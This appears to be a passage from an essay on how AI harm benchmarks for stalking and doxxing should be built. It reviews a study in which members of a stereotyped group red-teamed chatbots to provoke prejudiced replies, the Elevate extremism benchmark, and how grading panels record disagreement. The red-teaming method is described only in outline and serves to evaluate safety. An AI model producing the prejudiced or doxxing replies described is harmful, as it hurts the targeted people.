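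The researchers asked 117 applicants about their experience of the stereotype and screened them for symptoms of trauma. They excluded seven who showed signs such as disturbed sleep or emotional numbness. Each of the 20 people selected received 20 minutes of training, then spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to produce prejudiced replies about people like themselves. Most chose ChatGPT. Participants could use prompt templates from earlier research, and they rated each reply and explained why. Afterwards they had a break with a guided breathing exercise, as well as an interview and a debriefing.

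The participants made 82 attempts, averaging 6.7 turns each. They judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 too ambiguous to call.

#### What they noticed

Participants based scenarios about job interviews, private tutoring and dating on their own lives. They also objected to replies that a simple check for insults might miss. The most common fault, recorded 35 times, was an unstated assumption that graduates of regional universities are inferior. In 27 cases the chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. Some replies advised people to overcome discrimination through their own efforts, which participants consistently considered harmful.

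Participants also criticised the good replies. Chatbots expressed prejudice in many ways but argued against it in only a few, and one participant said the repeated safe answer felt hypocritical. This criticism would help anyone writing a category, because a definition based only on bad replies gives developers little idea of what a good reply should contain.

The study does not prove that outsiders would have missed these faults, because no outsiders did the same task. The participants believed their experience let them ask deeper questions, which is plausible but untested. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did. That is better evidence that the choice of grader affects the score, though it doesn't show whose ratings were right.

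#### What it cost them

The researchers gave participants psychological questionnaires before and after the task. The effect size in the table, Cohen's *d*, is the average change divided by the spread of changes among participants. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
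| Awareness of being stereotyped | Rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | About 0.27 |
| Positive feelings | No significant change | About 0.08 |

The first three results are fairly strong for such a small study. The fall in regard for the group is weaker, with a p-value of 0.049, and would not be significant after a standard correction for testing six measures. Kim and colleagues emphasise that personal self-esteem held steady, but their figures imply a small fall, which they could easily have missed with only 20 people.

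Five participants had reactions that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. These included a pounding heart, shame, and accepting the chatbot's prejudice without arguing. Several took the replies as society's real opinion of them, and one said "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Some people were relieved when they failed to provoke a prejudiced reply, but one participant who failed every time felt ashamed of having tried so hard to get a chatbot to call them inferior.

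Even so, most participants valued the experience and were willing to do it again. Fourteen said that 45 minutes was too short. They described pride in their skill and a sense of protecting others in their group. The researchers did not follow participants over a longer period, so the distress may have faded within hours or lasted for weeks. They also had no comparison group testing for prejudice against other people, so they can't separate the effect of being the target from the effect of reading offensive text.

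### How far this carries over to survivors

The main benefit probably carries over to stalking. Someone who has been stalked knows which ordinary questions her stalker asked and what reasons he gave for asking them, much as the Korean participants knew how a snobbish parent talks about a tutor.

The psychological results are a poor guide to how survivors would react. The researchers excluded people with signs of trauma, which are likely to be much more common among survivors of stalking or image-based abuse. Using the same screening with survivors could exclude many of the people whose experience matters most, but dropping it would expose them to a task that distressed even the people who passed. The source of the harm also differs, because a survivor may fear one particular person who is still looking for her, and a chatbot's reply might repeat something he said.

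Survivors can contribute without playing the abuser. They could write definitions, correct unrealistic scenarios and describe helpful replies, while trained testers try to provoke harmful ones. Specialists could check the replies first and show survivors only those that need their judgement. Kim and colleagues suggest counting a chatbot's good replies as achievements too, so that participants don't have to hope for painful ones. This would especially suit survivors.

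#### Pay, consent and support

Participants in the Korean study received $38 for a session of 120 to 150 minutes, or about $15 to $19 an hour. Kim and colleagues argue that pay should reflect emotional effort and lived expertise. A benchmark that treats survivors as experts should pay them at the same rate as its other specialists. Participants would have received the full amount even if they had stopped early. Otherwise, someone who needed the money might have continued despite being distressed.

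In the advertisement, the researchers warned applicants about offensive content, and they explained the risks again before the session. Survivors' consent needs to cover more than this, because developers may use a benchmark for years. Survivors should know who will see their accounts of abuse and whether companies may train models on them. They should be able to remove their material from later versions, and testers should tell them plainly that nobody can recall copies already released.

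Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress, and participants received contact details for free counselling for a week afterwards. Kim and colleagues did not test which of these measures helped. They warn that distress can appear later, so a project involving survivors should budget for months of support. A survivor organisation could provide it, but the benchmark's developers should pay for it.

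### Elevate, a test written by an outside body

The Elevate benchmark avoids some of these burdens by relying on specialists and simulated users. It tests whether chatbots encourage violent extremism, so it doesn't measure stalking, doxxing or image-based abuse. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 attack on two mosques in New Zealand, organises it with Digital Public Square.

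They thought earlier tests had focused on practical help, such as planning an attack, and neglected the period when someone's motivation is still developing. The Dadig case suggests that stalking tests have a similar gap.

Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, describe how the benchmark works. The team writes opening messages based on research into public sources. A panel of experts, including people who work directly with those leaving violent extremism, checks the messages. A simulated user then holds a conversation with the chatbot, and judges score it. The team planned to compare human and AI judges against the experts' verdicts.

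In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), an interview published in November, Mackenzie Rice of the foundation says the team tested 11 chatbots with two kinds of conversation. In one, a simulated user seeks information, and the chatbot should recognise when to refuse or answer only in part. In the other, the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid making it more extreme. A stalking benchmark could divide its conversations the same way, with one set about finding the council member and another about how much she deserves to suffer.

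Governments, civil society groups, researchers and technology platforms helped shape the scoring criteria in workshops. The team kept the three areas with the most agreement, the first of which is avoiding ideological escalation. Choosing by agreement gives the criteria broad support, but it could drop the council member's address from a doxxing benchmark, because people disagree about that case.

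The foundation has ties to the companies it tests. OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Christchurch Call in 2023, according to Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023). This doesn't show that either company influenced the results, but a benchmark should publish what each participant asked for and what changed in response. In *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety*, Ash (2026), the foundation's chief executive, accepts that mixed groups have different incentives and often struggle to agree, but argues that difficult problems need them. Ash has an obvious interest in the argument, though a benchmark written without developers would lose their knowledge of real use.

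Elevate's choice of experts suggests that stalking tests could also draw on staff who run programmes for abusive men. These staff hear how the men justify themselves, while survivors may know this from only one case.

### Dividing the authority

Different groups could control different decisions about the categories. A law could set a minimum list of harms that every benchmark must cover, specialists could write the definitions, and independent graders could apply them. Developers could supply information about real use and comment on drafts but would have no vote.

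For the council member's address, the law might require only that a benchmark cover doxxing. It should leave specialists free to include lawful disclosures, because a benchmark limited to unlawful ones would exclude this case. Survivor organisations could then write the definition with journalists and people who work on threats to politicians. They might agree that a chatbot fails if it gives the address to someone who wants to frighten her, but that it should help a reporter check whether she lives in her district, which it could often do without naming the street. The graders would apply these rules without deciding for themselves how much privacy an official deserves.

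Parts of this arrangement already exist. Steel and colleagues, who are academics, tested products against six of a legislature's seven categories. They left out child sexual abuse material, which outside testers often have no lawful way to test. A legislature that requires such a category therefore needs to authorise someone to test it. A bill can fail or take years to pass, so specialists shouldn't wait for one before writing definitions.

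*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues) separates definitions from grading. It turns experts' concepts and existing benchmarks into 809 measures of how chatbots affect people. A language model graded 48,540 simulated conversations, and experts reviewed some of its verdicts. Most of the experts agreed with the model in 83.3% of the reviewed cases (kappa 0.67). This suggests that a grader can apply definitions written by others reasonably well, though perhaps less well for stalking.

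The chatbots' rankings also changed with the weight given to each measure. Whoever sets the weights can therefore overrule the people who wrote the definitions. If doxxing counted for 1% of the total score, a developer could ignore even an excellent definition of it with little effect on its score. The organisers should fix the weights before they see any results, or publish a separate score for each category without a total.

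#### Recording disagreement

In Elevate, a chatbot fails a conversation if most judges vote to fail it. Rice defends this rule by arguing that people reasonably disagree about where the risk begins. But a majority verdict doesn't show how close the vote was. The table gives invented votes from a panel of nine on whether a chatbot should withhold the council member's address.

| What the user says | Survivor organisations | Journalists and civil liberties lawyers | Independent researchers | Total for withholding |
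|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no reason | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 9 |
| Wants to check that she lives in her district | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 9 |
| Wants her to be afraid to go home | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |

Under majority rule, revealing the address would be an equally clear failure in the first and third cases. But in the first, replacing one panel member from a survivor organisation with another journalist could reverse the verdict. Who appoints the panel may therefore matter more than any rule it writes, and no single candidate should have that power.

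The organisers should publish the votes by group, with a short reason from each side. They could base the main score on cases where at least seven of the nine agree and report the others separately as contested. Kim and colleagues similarly included a label for ambiguous replies, which participants used for 17% of their attempts. Readers could apply their own rule to the contested cases. A newspaper choosing a research tool might accept a chatbot that reveals an official's address when the user gives no reason, while a women's refuge might reject it.
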